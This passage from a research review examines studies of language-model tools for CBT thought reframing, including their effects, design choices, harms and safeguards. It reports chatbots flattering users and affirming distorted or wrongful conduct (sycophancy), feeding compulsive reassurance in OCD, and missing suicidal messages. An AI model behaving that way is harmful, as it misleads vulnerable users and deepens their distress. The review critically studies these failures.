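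Users could also report a suggestion as inappropriate. They reported 301 of 46,593, or 0.65 per cent, and none of those mentioned suicide or self-harm. In a few dozen, the model had repeated the user's harsh words about themselves, as in "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best." The true number of bad suggestions is probably higher, since many people would ignore a bad one and choose another.

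### How many people felt better

Sharma and colleagues ran several experiments in parallel, so the study's best-known figures come from 1,922 of the participants. Of these, 67.64 per cent reported a less intense emotion after the exercise, 24.56 per cent reported no change and 7.80 per cent felt worse, mostly by a single point. The average fall was 1.90 points on the ten-point scale. The reframe helped 65.65 per cent deal with the thought, by their own account. The average helpfulness rating was 3.33 out of 5, slightly above the neutral midpoint.

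People who initially rated their emotion above 7 reported a larger fall than the rest (2.13 points against 0.95), and Sharma and colleagues suggest that these people may have more to gain from restructuring. But a high rating has more room to fall, and people often look for help at a bad moment that would have passed anyway. They also rated the tool lower on every other measure, including helpfulness (3.09 against 3.49). The lower ratings are easier to explain if part of their improvement had little to do with the reframe.

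The figures also leave out people who quit before the final survey, who made up 64 per cent of the 43,347 who agreed to take part. This is normal for online self-help, where dropout commonly runs from 70 to 99.5 per cent, but people who found the exercise useless were probably more likely to leave. If the same proportion left this part of the study and none of them felt better, then about 24 per cent of those who started it got relief. The true figure is probably between 24 and 68 per cent.

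A rating given straight after the exercise is reasonable evidence that a person finished it calmer. It doesn't show whether the calm lasted until the next day, whether the new thought was true, or whether the person could reframe the next one alone. In the survey, 67.38 per cent agreed that they had learned how to deal with future negative thoughts, but nobody tested this prediction. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only short-term outcomes.

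### Who got less from it

The table compares some of the groups in a separate analysis. A model sorted people's thoughts by subject with 73 per cent accuracy, so the groups for loneliness, work and so on are approximate.

| Group | Number | Fall in emotion (points) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for comparison | | 1.89 | 3.19 |
| Hopelessness | 70 | 1.11 | 2.66 |
| Loneliness | 146 | 1.56 | 2.74 |
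| Work | 258 | 2.31 | 3.54 |
| Parenting | 36 | 2.06 | 3.69 |
| Ages 13–14 | 146 | 1.84 | 2.94 |
| Ages 15–17 | 149 | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| Ages 35–44 | 109 | 2.15 | 3.40 |
| Male | 258 | 2.19 | 2.95 |
| Female | 646 | 1.92 | 3.21 |

Men found the reframes less helpful than women did, but their emotions eased at least as much, so Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the tool worked less well for men holds only for some measures. People who had only reached middle school also gave lower ratings, but most of them were presumably young, so education may not be the reason.

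The results for hopelessness and loneliness are more worrying. Some users with complicated problems called the suggestions "superficial" or "hard to relate to". A lonely person's thought may also be largely accurate. In that case, rewording it won't change much, but a plan to see somebody might.

Sharma and colleagues suspected that wording was part of the problem for adolescents. They had GPT-3 rewrite its suggestions in a casual style that a ten-year-old could follow, replacing "valuable" with "awesome", for example, and showed the new versions to a random half of the users. Among 148 people aged 13 and 14, helpfulness rose from 2.77 to 3.17, a 14.44 per cent gain that brought it close to the overall average. This group also found the reframes more believable. Among 174 people aged 15 to 17, helpfulness rose by a similar amount, from 2.76 to 3.19. Adults showed no significant change, and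 some disliked the casual tone. The samples are small, but rewording the suggestions takes only one extra instruction to the model.

### The missing comparison

Sharma and colleagues also tested four features of the tool by giving each one to a random half of the users in that experiment.

| Feature | Participants | Result with the feature, against without it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the situation | 1,636 | Slightly more helpful reframes (3.31 against 3.22) |
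| Describing the emotion | 4,016 | Less believable reframes (3.72 against 3.87) |
| Definitions, examples and tips | 1,850 | No significant difference |
| Further suggestions on request | 2,165 | Larger fall in emotion (2.19 points against 1.77) |

The second result surprised the researchers. Their explanation is that people expected the model to respond to the emotion they had named, but it didn't.

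The last result is the source of the often quoted "23.73 per cent greater reduction" in negative emotion, which is 0.42 of a point in absolute terms. There are reasons to doubt it. The option made no significant difference to the other four outcomes, and the p-value of 0.019 would not pass a simple correction for testing five outcomes, which requires a value below 0.01. Only 38.6 per cent of the people who had the option used it, so if it did nothing for the others, it must have reduced its users' negative emotion by about a full extra point. But Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference in how far negative emotion fell between people who used the option and people who had it but didn't use it. Users did rate their reframes as more helpful, but people who choose to keep working on a reframe may differ from people who stop.

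Both groups in all of these experiments had the model's suggestions, so the study can't separate the model's contribution from the effect of writing down a thought, naming a feeling or taking five minutes to calm down. A paper worksheet might have helped nearly as much, or people might have given up before finishing it.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a randomised comparison in which some participants used an AI tool for CBT, not just reframing, on their own for six weeks, and others used digital workbooks. The AI group engaged more with the exercises and materials, but their clinical outcomes were no better. Within the AI group, people who used the personalised features more had a stronger reduction in anxiety. That is a reason to study those features further, although people who are already improving may use a tool more.

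### Feedback in an online course

A Japanese trial came closer to isolating what automated feedback adds to restructuring. Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, randomly assigned 1,187 adults to a course of internet-based CBT with automated feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. Each of the six weekly sessions had a 15-minute video and a seven-column thought record. Nobody got help from a therapist.

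The program gave two kinds of feedback. An animated character responded sympathetically, with a matching smile or sad face, and the program gave advice about filling in the form, for example when someone had written a feeling in the space for a thought. In the version without feedback, the character kept a neutral face and made remarks such as "Uh-huh". So and colleagues told both groups that the course used "the latest technology", without saying which version they had. This is an unusually good control because the two courses were otherwise identical.

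The table gives average scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27.

| Group | People | Start | Week 7 | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course with feedback | 396 | 8.79 | 7.90 | 7.37 |
| Course without feedback | 397 | 8.73 | 7.75 | 7.17 |
| Waiting list | 394 | 8.81 | 8.28 | 7.86 |

Neither course did significantly better than the waiting list, and the two courses did not differ significantly from each other. At the last assessment, the advantage over the waiting list was 0.47 points with feedback (95 per cent confidence interval −0.18 to 1.13) and 0.62 points without it (−0.04 to 1.28). The smallest difference that patients would notice is about 3 points, according to So and colleagues. Both intervals end well below 3 points, so the trial gives fairly strong evidence against a worthwhile average effect in this group. However, most participants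 had mild symptoms, which left less room for improvement, and many hardly used the course.

Feedback did keep more people completing thought records. In the first week, only about half of the participants in each course completed one. By the sixth week, around 30 per cent did so without feedback and a little over 40 per cent with it. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

So and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the sympathetic messages, because people who received one in the first week had about ten times the odds of completing an exercise in every later week. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial itself, because people had to start a thought record to receive a message, which excluded anyone who had already dropped out. The higher odds may arise mostly because people who begin a course are more likely to continue it.

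Another analysis covered people who had symptoms at the start and attended at least three sessions. Three months after the course, fewer of those who received feedback scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 than of those on the waiting list. But people on the waiting list had no sessions to attend, so the analysis compares the course's most persistent users with a group that also includes less persistent people.

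The paper appeared in January 2026, but its software seems to predate modern language models. It compared what people typed with 28,718 earlier records, and the ethics approval number, 20150807, suggests that the trial dates from about 2015. A current model could comment on a thought record much more intelligently, which might improve the results. But the trial against digital workbooks used generative AI and still found more engagement without better outcomes. This would make sense if restructuring adds little to an online course, as the study of internet-based CBT mentioned earlier found, because completing more thought records would then help little.

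### The case for supplying the reframe

The program from So and colleagues commented on what people wrote and left the reframe to them. The tool at Mental Health America offers finished reframes, and many users said they wanted them because they felt stuck or couldn't think of an alternative in the moment. One wrote, "My own reframes are difficult, and AI gives multiple other perspectives to consider." People with the most intense emotions also believed their final reframes less, which suggests that reframing is hardest when people need it most.

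Some people are unlikely to come up with a reframe unless they are given one. The young people who began CBT with weak restructuring skills still had weak skills at the end, even with a therapist's help. A tool that only asks such people questions may leave them with the original thought and feeling that they failed an exercise.

There are two objections to having the model write the reframe. The first is that a supplied reframe feels imposed. In *HealMe*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that clients may hear it as preaching and that direct suggestions can weaken their motivation to change. The second is that a supplied reframe teaches little, because the person doesn't practise reframing the thought. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool carries this risk. They cite research on learning in which practice that feels harder produces longer-lasting skills, and warn against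 removing all "productive struggle" from the exercise.

A reframe could feel imposed or welcome whether or not it teaches the person anything. There is some evidence about how supplied reframes feel, but very little about what people learn from them.

### Whose words are they?

The clearest evidence on whether people feel better comes from *Rewriting the Self*, in which 28 people wrote about a recent stressful experience. All but one were graduate students, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, following the steps of cognitive restructuring but showing only the finished text. Participants rated their feelings and their attitude to the text before and after reading the new version.

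| Measure | Average change | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of emotion (1 to 10) | −1.39 | 75.0% fell |
| Negative feelings (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 60.7% fell |
| Positive feelings (1 to 5) | +0.05 | 32.1% rose |
| Text fits who I am now (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 67.9% fell |
| Text fits who I want to be (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 53.6% rose |
| Text feels like mine (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 78.6% fell |

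The fall in ownership isn't surprising, because participants first rated something they had written themselves and then something a machine had written. Most of them still felt better, so a person evidently doesn't need to feel that a reframe is their own to get some immediate relief from it. Without a control group, though, we can't say how much of the relief came from the reframe.

The interviews help explain the mixed reactions. Some participants liked reading encouragement in their own voice, and one said it sounded "like me affirming those things". Others objected to this. One asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" about sentences that began with "I" and set her tasks. Another deleted a statement that she would "commit" to embracing her identity, since she wasn't confident enough to say it aloud. A participant whose visa prevented him from visiting his family called a line about finding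 ways to stay connected "empty talk". The model had too little information about his situation to write anything useful, and changing the pronoun wouldn't have helped.

Several participants said they would accept the same ideas more readily if a separate voice addressed them as "you", or if they could choose from several options. Both changes are easy. The tool in this study was also an extreme case, because it rewrote a whole personal account and offered only one version. Someone who picks one of three sentences and edits it has more control. In the Mental Health America study, 80 per cent of people said they believed in their reframe, though the survey question didn't distinguish reframes they had written from ones they had copied.

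### Models that ask questions

If supplying the answer is the problem, a developer can have the model ask questions instead. Xiao and colleagues' HealMe works in three steps. It asks the client to separate the facts from their feelings about them, then to think of other ways to see the situation, perhaps by imagining what they would tell a friend. Finally, it responds with sympathy and suggestions. Xiao and colleagues trained a small open model, LLaMA2-7b-chat, on 900 such conversations, in which ChatGPT played both therapist and client.

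Two psychologists then scored conversations between HealMe and a client simulated by ChatGPT. HealMe averaged 2.13 out of 3 overall, compared with 1.75 for the same model without the training. But when the two psychologists scored a sample of the training conversations, their overall scores differed by 0.96 on average, much more than the 0.38 gap between the models. Both models also had the same three-step instructions, so the test shows at most that training helps a model follow those steps. It didn't compare questions with a supplied reframe. In a separate test with real people, some clients' negative feelings fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, but we can't infer the usual result from the best individual cases.

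Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, used instructions alone to get GPT-4 to ask more questions. Their version, LLM4CBT, is told to reflect the patient's feelings instead of offering solutions, and to use the "downward arrow", a technique in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true. They gave it patients' remarks from 366 real counselling conversations and checked whether it responded with the same type of reply as the human therapist, such as a question or a solution. The match rose from 16.21 per cent with ordinary instructions to 43.38 per cent with LLM4CBT.

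This shows that GPT-4's tendency to reassure people too quickly is easy to change. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can tell when to ask a question. Questions made up 51 per cent of the human therapists' replies in these conversations, so a program that always replied with a question would have scored higher than LLM4CBT. The model was also given only the patient's latest remark, and another model did the labelling. In one simulated conversation, LLM4CBT did stop asking questions when a traumatised patient wasn't ready to talk. Kim and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and want licensed therapists to supervise any real use.

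*Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found subtler problems with real users. In the study, 19 people aged 18 to 23 held 95 conversations with a GPT-4 chatbot that five mental health professionals had helped design. Four other professionals who read the transcripts did agree that the chatbot followed the stages of restructuring, and one said its questions were similar to those she would ask.

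But they also found that a question can impose an answer, just as a statement can. The chatbot sometimes supplied the evidence against a thought before the person had looked for any. It ended some questions with "right?", and one reviewer noted that anxious people will often agree with that just to please. It took "maybe" as a yes, when in therapy it is often closer to a no. When someone gave a weak example, or none, it replied "That's a great example!" It also treated all unpleasant feelings as mistakes, and one reviewer noted that it had challenged anger that might well have been healthy. When a user's replies became short and bored, it carried on with the next step, where a therapist would have asked what was wrong.

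The chatbot wrote 2.6 times as many words as its users, which is too many for a method in which the client is supposed to do the thinking. Developers could probably fix several of these faults, which belong to a 2024-style GPT-4 chatbot with ten example conversations in its prompt. Guided discovery also depends on noticing whether a person is really persuaded. A text-only chatbot has very little evidence for judging that, and this problem is likely to last longer.

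### Does asking work as well as telling?

One recent tool leaves the reframe to the user. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large American technology company discussed a stressful situation with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot asked 11 questions in a fixed order, first about the situation, then about the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and only then about other ways of seeing the situation. It could acknowledge an answer or ask for more detail, but it was instructed not to offer advice or reframes.

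Stress about the situation fell by an average of 0.29 on a five-point scale, but the study had no control group. Participants said the questions helped them organise their thoughts and find next steps, though some found the conversation scripted. Users write their own reframes, but the chatbot is less neutral than its instructions suggest because its designers had already decided what kind of reframe it should encourage. It asks how seeing the trigger "as a challenge rather than a threat" would change the person's response, then invites them to view challenges as opportunities. Someone with an abusive manager might reasonably reject both ideas.

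The average improvement was about 7 per cent of the scale's full range here, 15 per cent in *Rewriting the Self* and 21 per cent at Mental Health America. These differences don't show that supplied reframes work better, because the participants, the questions and probably the starting levels of distress also differed. People who visit a mental health website when upset have more room to improve than employees who respond to an invitation. None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive a reframe or find their own, then tested how they handled a new thought without help.

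For now, a model should probably ask the person for their own reframe first and, if they get stuck, offer several suggestions with an easy way to reject them all. This is close to what Young and Beck allow a therapist to do when a patient can't find the automatic thought. The suggestions could come sooner for a person in acute distress. A tool meant to teach reframing could wait a little longer each time before offering them.

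A model can also help by pointing out what people have worked out for themselves. In *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a restructuring chatbot, Thought-GPS, to detect five kinds of change in a user's thinking. For example, when someone considers new evidence, a card labelled "Check the Facts" appears beside the conversation and links to what they wrote. Users can mark a card as wrong. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to use the chatbot with or without the cards. Those who had the cards reported a clearer idea of how they might change and more motivation to reflect on their progress.

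The idea suits guided discovery well because it credits the user and provides evidence that can be checked. But people may also come to believe they have made progress because they read it on a card, and the study measured how they felt about their progress after a single session. Participants distinguished between having an insight during the conversation and reaching their goal.

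## What can go wrong when a model only reframes?

A tool that only reframes thoughts doesn't diagnose anyone or plan treatment, so it avoids many of the mistakes a therapist can make. But it suggests a different way of thinking with very little information about the person. The suggestion may dismiss a real problem or reinforce a thought that should have been questioned. Other problems depend on how people use the tool. Someone may bring it the same worry ten times in an evening, mention suicide halfway through the exercise, or keep talking after the exercise ends.

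### When the thought is true

If Ruth really has tired of the friendship, "She is sick of me" would be a fair summary, and a reframe about her difficulties at home would only delay a conversation the two of them need to have. The harm is greater if the thought is "my husband will hit me if I'm late" or "my manager passes me over because I'm black". Labelling the first "fortune telling" or the second "mind reading" implies that the problem lies in the person's thinking. For someone with a new lump, "most lumps are harmless" is balanced and accurate, but they still need to see a doctor.

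The same sentence can express a true thought or a distorted one, so even a more capable model couldn't reliably distinguish them from that sentence alone. A therapist can't at first either, but can ask about the thought and return to it the next week.

Models do make this mistake. GPT-3.5 had difficulty telling distorted thoughts from ordinary ones, and GPT-4 found two distortions in the Bangladeshi woman's account of her husband's abuse. It is harder to say how often models make this mistake when people use a reframing tool, because the study at Mental Health America could not check visitors' thoughts.

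Careful instructions may reduce the damage. Xu and colleagues tell the model behind Thought-GPS that a reframe is a more complete thought that "still respects the difficult parts of the situation". They require it to use tentative phrases such as "it might be" and forbid it to tell anyone "you are catastrophizing". *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that TeaBot, another restructuring chatbot, can decline to answer when it has low confidence in its classification. That safeguard is sensible, but a model could classify "he'll hit me if I'm late" as fortune telling with high confidence when the husband really is violent.

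It would be safer to ask what has happened before, and to offer a next step if the answer supports the thought. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in Britain who had mental health diagnoses and used chatbots for support. One man who was worried about work said ChatGPT had asked whether he could talk to his manager. That can help whether or not the worry is exaggerated. Suggesting that someone talk to a violent husband could be dangerous, so if a user describes abuse, the exercise should probably end with a referral to a specialist service.

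### When the model agrees with a distorted thought

A model can also fail by being too agreeable. Someone writes, "She is sick of me, so I've stopped answering her too", and the model replies that this sounds painful and that it makes sense to protect yourself. The reply is kind, but it treats a guess about the other person's feelings as a fact and approves of a decision based on it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

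Models are prone to sycophancy when people bring them personal problems. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that people who want advice usually ask open questions and seldom state a belief that a model could mark as right or wrong. Tests of whether a model gives in on factual questions will therefore miss much of this sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured it more directly, partly with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the consensus of readers. On average, models affirmed the writers' actions in 51 per cent of these cases, and in 47 per cent of cases with a set of statements that mentioned problematic actions. Reddit readers can misjudge conduct, and approving of an action isn't quite the same as accepting a distorted thought,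 though the model does both in the example about Ruth.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to find those in which people sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Relationships are also a common subject of automatic thoughts. Anthropic says this happens because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and because Claude gets only one side of the story (quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist, *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*).

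*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* summarises research in which sycophantic replies left people more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Such replies would strengthen the vicious cycle for someone who withdraws from friends because of what they imagine those friends think.

Developers can train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic wrote artificial training examples about relationships, and its next model, Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in that area and improved in others too. Anthropic tested its own model with its own classifier, but the size of the drop is encouraging.

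But a low sycophancy rate isn't enough. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents another training method, warns that a model trained to push back may criticise people who did nothing wrong. A developer could halve a tool's sycophancy rate by making it argue with everyone, including the woman whose husband hits her. The paper therefore reports excessive criticism alongside sycophancy, and anyone testing a reframing tool should do the same.

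A thought record itself offers some protection, because people have to list evidence on both sides before they reach a conclusion. This works only if the model evaluates that evidence carefully. The chatbot that replied "That's a great example!" to weak examples, or to none, followed the right steps but was sycophantic at each one.

### When reframing becomes reassurance

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have obsessions, which are unwanted, distressing thoughts, and compulsions, which are things they do to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. The answer brings relief for a while, but then the doubt returns and the person asks again.

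Someone who fears that they hit a cyclist on the way home might fill in a thought record and conclude, "I would have felt a bump, and I didn't." Doing this once is ordinary restructuring, but by the tenth record of the evening it has become the equivalent of driving back to check the road. The tenth reframe may be as accurate as the first, so nobody could see the problem by reading it on its own.

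Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* how reassurance can interfere with exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD. In this treatment, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. They have to stay uncertain long enough to learn that the disaster doesn't happen, and an answer that comes too early can prevent that. Relatives who keep answering may make the symptoms worse, but they eventually get tired, whereas a chatbot can address each exact doubt immediately for as long as the patient keeps asking.

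Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for OCD and found that 31 described compulsions involving AI. One poster's friends thought the poster was getting better, but the poster was now taking those worries to ChatGPT. Another found ChatGPT harder to resist than a web search because its reassurance was so specific. In one case ChatGPT refused to continue, while another poster reported that a chatbot had encouraged compulsions. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and categorized them by herself, so her study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

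Models often miss the anxiety that may lie behind a question. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) tested three models on questions like those people with health anxiety or OCD might ask. Depending on the model, 24 to 57 per cent of the replies gave direct reassurance, and at most 24 per cent offered help with the anxiety itself. One question came from someone worried about rabies who wasn't sure they had even been touched. ChatGPT and Qwen explained that the risk was very low but did not address the possible anxiety. Gemini failed to recognise that the risk was low, which could well have made the anxiety worse.

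A larger test had more favourable results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play users with various psychological vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots' replies for concerning behaviour. Scores were lowest for simulated users with OCD and for those who mainly wanted reassurance. They were higher when a user with OCD also sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky action.

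This is good evidence that chatbots rarely say anything alarming to someone with OCD in a single conversation. But each conversation lasted ten turns at most, and compulsive reassurance seeking can go on for weeks. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with learning in treatment. Their concern is based on its similarity to reassurance from relatives, which seems a reasonable basis for caution.

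Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer questions that a person keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. She didn't test either idea. A reframing tool could also count how often someone returns to the same worry and, after a few times, ask what it would be like to leave the question unanswered. It would need to keep a record of earlier worries, which some people would not want. It also shouldn't be too strict, since Zaboski and colleagues stress that never answering isn't ideal either.

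### When someone mentions suicide during the exercise

Some automatic thoughts are warning signs. "My family would be better off without me" contains mind reading, and a model might start looking for evidence against it when the person needs urgent help. A tool therefore needs a rule for responding to warning signs in what users write, as well as a filter on its own suggestions.

Thought-GPS has such a rule. After each message, the model decides whether there is a safety concern and, if so, how serious it is.

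| Risk | What the person has written | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Vague or passive distress, with no intent | Replies briefly and warmly, then continues the exercise |
| Moderate | Thoughts of dying or self-harm that are more intense or keep coming back, without any mention of meaning to act, of how or when, or of suicide as a way out | Acknowledges this seriously, checks in once, then continues more slowly and gently |
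| High | Suicide or self-harm as a solution; a stated intent, plan, means or time; or current self-harm | Stops the exercise, says that a member of the team will make contact, and gives brief crisis information |

The model rates how dangerous a message is, but ordinary program code stops the exercise if the rating is high enough, so the model can't finish the reframe first. The code acts only on that rating, so if the model rates a dangerous message as moderate, the exercise continues.

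The grading makes sense because a tool that stopped at every dark remark would turn away many people who were only sad, and some of them would probably learn to leave such remarks out. Xu and colleagues introduced the grading after a clinical psychologist who reviewed the prototype said that general distress and acute risk called for different responses.

The middle level is the most doubtful. Someone with recurring thoughts of death gets one gentle question before the exercise resumes. A therapist would normally ask whether they have a plan, because people who do don't always mention it. The promise that a team member will make contact also depends on having staff to do it. In the study, a trained interviewer watched all 30 sessions live and could stop them. On a public website without such staff, the same wording would be a false promise to someone in danger.

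No participant showed signs of acute risk, so the study never used the stop rule. Xu and colleagues say that their safeguards are not a validated risk assessment system and that the study did not rely on them.

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a chatbot that bypasses ChatGPT when it detects talk of suicide and shows a prewritten message with crisis lines. Another, Clare R, also blocks further use of the app. HopeBot, which screens people for depression, failed to recognise simulated suicidal messages and offered general assurances. Several studies reported no detailed procedure beyond telling users to seek help elsewhere in an emergency.

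Relying on users to know when to stop would be a mistake. Many of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed said that in a crisis they would turn to a person, but most of them were imagining the crisis. One participant pointed out that a suicidal person may not have the insight to accept that they need help.

### When the exercise turns into counselling

The tool at Mental Health America consists mostly of boxes to fill in, so users have little room to wander off the subject. With a chatbot, a person may finish the reframe about Ruth, ask, "Why do all my friendships end like this?" and then start talking about their childhood. Each reply may be a sensible answer to the previous message, but the model is now choosing which subjects to pursue and how, which is part of leading therapy, and nobody has assessed the person or will follow up.

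Some people come to use chatbots in this open-ended way. One woman told Purohit and Heuer that she had talked to ChatGPT extensively after giving birth, when she knew she wasn't feeling well. She wanted company more than a solution. Another participant had used it for about four months and treated it like a friend. Purohit and Heuer worry that a chatbot may encourage people to dissect their thoughts endlessly, because no therapist is there to set the pace. They base this concern on their interpretation of the interviews and did not measure the effect.

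In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, concerning chatbot behaviour increased as conversations went on. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so ordinary conversations may deteriorate more slowly or not at all. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk can also build up over days or weeks without any single unsafe reply. If so, a filter that checks one reply at a time won't catch it.

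The most direct safeguard is to give the exercise an end. Xu and colleagues divide theirs into stages, and program code limits the number of turns in each stage and controls when the conversation ends. But an exercise can also move too quickly. The psychologist who tested an early version found that it sometimes moved on before exploring the belief behind a thought.

A second possibility is to correct the conversation early. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the chatbot continue. For at least five turns, its later replies were less concerning by about 0.4 of a point on a ten-point scale. The improvement is modest, and the method depends on the program detecting the bad reply.

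### Privacy and dependence

A completed thought record is very private, and it often contains information about other people. The one about Ruth mentions her son's illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the United States, the privacy rules for medical records don't automatically apply to chatbots, even those marketed for mental health. Worry about privacy can also become a symptom. One of Barkhuff's posters had found it helpful to confess to ChatGPT, then panicked when they realised that the conversations weren't private and that there seemed to be no way to delete them.

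The best evidence on dependence concerns advice in general. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to use no AI. People usually prefer to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The effect is small, and much of it seemed to come from feeling understood. A five-minute exercise with a fixed end probably carries less of this risk than a chatbot that is always available.

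Much of the other research on dependence can't separate cause from effect. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Some heavy users may therefore have been unwell before they started using chatbots.

### How common are these harms?

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health. They list 22 kinds of harm, which come from the 32 papers that contain arguments and no new data. Privacy appears in 13 of those papers, invented information and bias in 12 each, and sycophancy in nine. Researchers worry about these problems, but Diel and colleagues say it remains unclear how often the harms occur or how much they affect people.

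Another 29 papers did collect or review evidence about using chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen of them mostly tested models by judging their replies to invented messages. These tests can show that a model can reply badly, but a real user might ignore the bad reply. One survey suggested that regular users rarely encounter harmful content. The review deliberately excluded research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Its searches ended in November 2025.

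The strongest evidence in the review concerns a less dramatic harm, which is that people who always receive a finished reframe may not learn to write their own. In several experiments, people who handed a mental task such as essay writing to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. This somewhat supports the concern, although writing essays and questioning one's thoughts are different skills.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

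Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed the safeguards in 21 studies of mental health chatbots. Developers most often trained the model on selected material (12 studies) or gave it careful instructions (nine). Few studies had people watching while the chatbot was in use, and only two formally monitored harmful events. The table separates the safeguards backed by some evidence from those that the review only describes.

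| Safeguard | Where it was used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the chatbot on invented users before release | Woebot, with up to 42 invented users | It gave no diagnoses, clinical advice or offensive language |
| Extra software that interprets messages and guides the model | Limbic | Clinicians rated the system higher with the extra software |
| Clinicians supervising every reply | Therabot | Staff stepped in 13 times to correct replies, such as inappropriate medical advice |
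| Recording unwanted events during a trial | Woebot | Four undesired replies, including one that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm |
| Instructions to avoid inappropriate replies | HopeBot | It missed simulated suicidal messages |
| Prewritten crisis messages, or blocking the app | Several chatbots, including Clare R | Described only |
| Declining to answer when unsure | TeaBot | Described only |

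Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection consistently appeared to do better than simpler ones. That is plausible, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show which layer made the difference. The 13 corrections at Therabot are probably the most useful result for anyone designing a tool without staff, because they show that a model trained on expert-written material still made mistakes that someone had to correct.

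Five of the studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it left out the people most likely to need a crisis rule. Anyone can open a public reframing website, including people these studies excluded.

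## What happens when a model runs a whole CBT session?

Language models are good at answering a single message from a client. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (2025) describes a spring 2024 test in which six models and eight trainee therapists in Hannover responded to ten short scenes from therapy, such as one in which a patient cries after failing to complete a difficult task. For each scene, the models and trainees described what the patient was probably thinking and feeling, how they would continue the treatment, and what they would say next. Two licensed psychotherapists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

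The models averaged 4.21 and the trainees 3.18. After a five-hour workshop and five weeks with training materials on behavioural activation, the trainees' average rose to 3.72. With the same materials added to their prompts, the models reached 4.28. There were only eight trainees, and they filled in a long questionnaire by hand, which probably shortened their answers. Still, the result is consistent with Mind Companion's, whose replies experts also rated above a therapist's.

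No patient answered any of these replies, though, and leading a session involves decisions that don't show up in a single reply. When a patient raises several problems, for example, a therapist would pick one and keep to it. Suppose the person waiting to hear from Ruth also mentions an argument at work and several bad nights. A model could respond to each remark with sympathy and a sensible question, and after half an hour they would have discussed three problems without working on any of them.

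If the person then says, "I know she's probably busy, but I still feel sick about it", another question about the evidence wouldn't help, however well phrased. The therapist would try something else, such as planning the phone call. The therapist would also listen for what the person leaves out, since someone who talks at length about one friend's silence and never mentions anyone else may have no one else to turn to.

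Occasional mistakes also add up over a session. A half-hour text session contains roughly 25 therapist replies. If 98 per cent of a model's replies were good, and its mistakes were independent, about 40 per cent of its sessions would contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, but rating replies individually would make the model look almost perfect.

### Volunteers and a model with the same clients

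Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, compared whole sessions (NLP stands for natural language processing). They worked with an online service where volunteers with 25 to 40 hours of training offer single sessions of CBT by text. Seven of these peer counsellors spent over a year writing instructions to make OpenAI's models follow the same method. They tried the versions on their own problems, in 109 sessions altogether, and revised the instructions when something went wrong. By the end they were using GPT-4.

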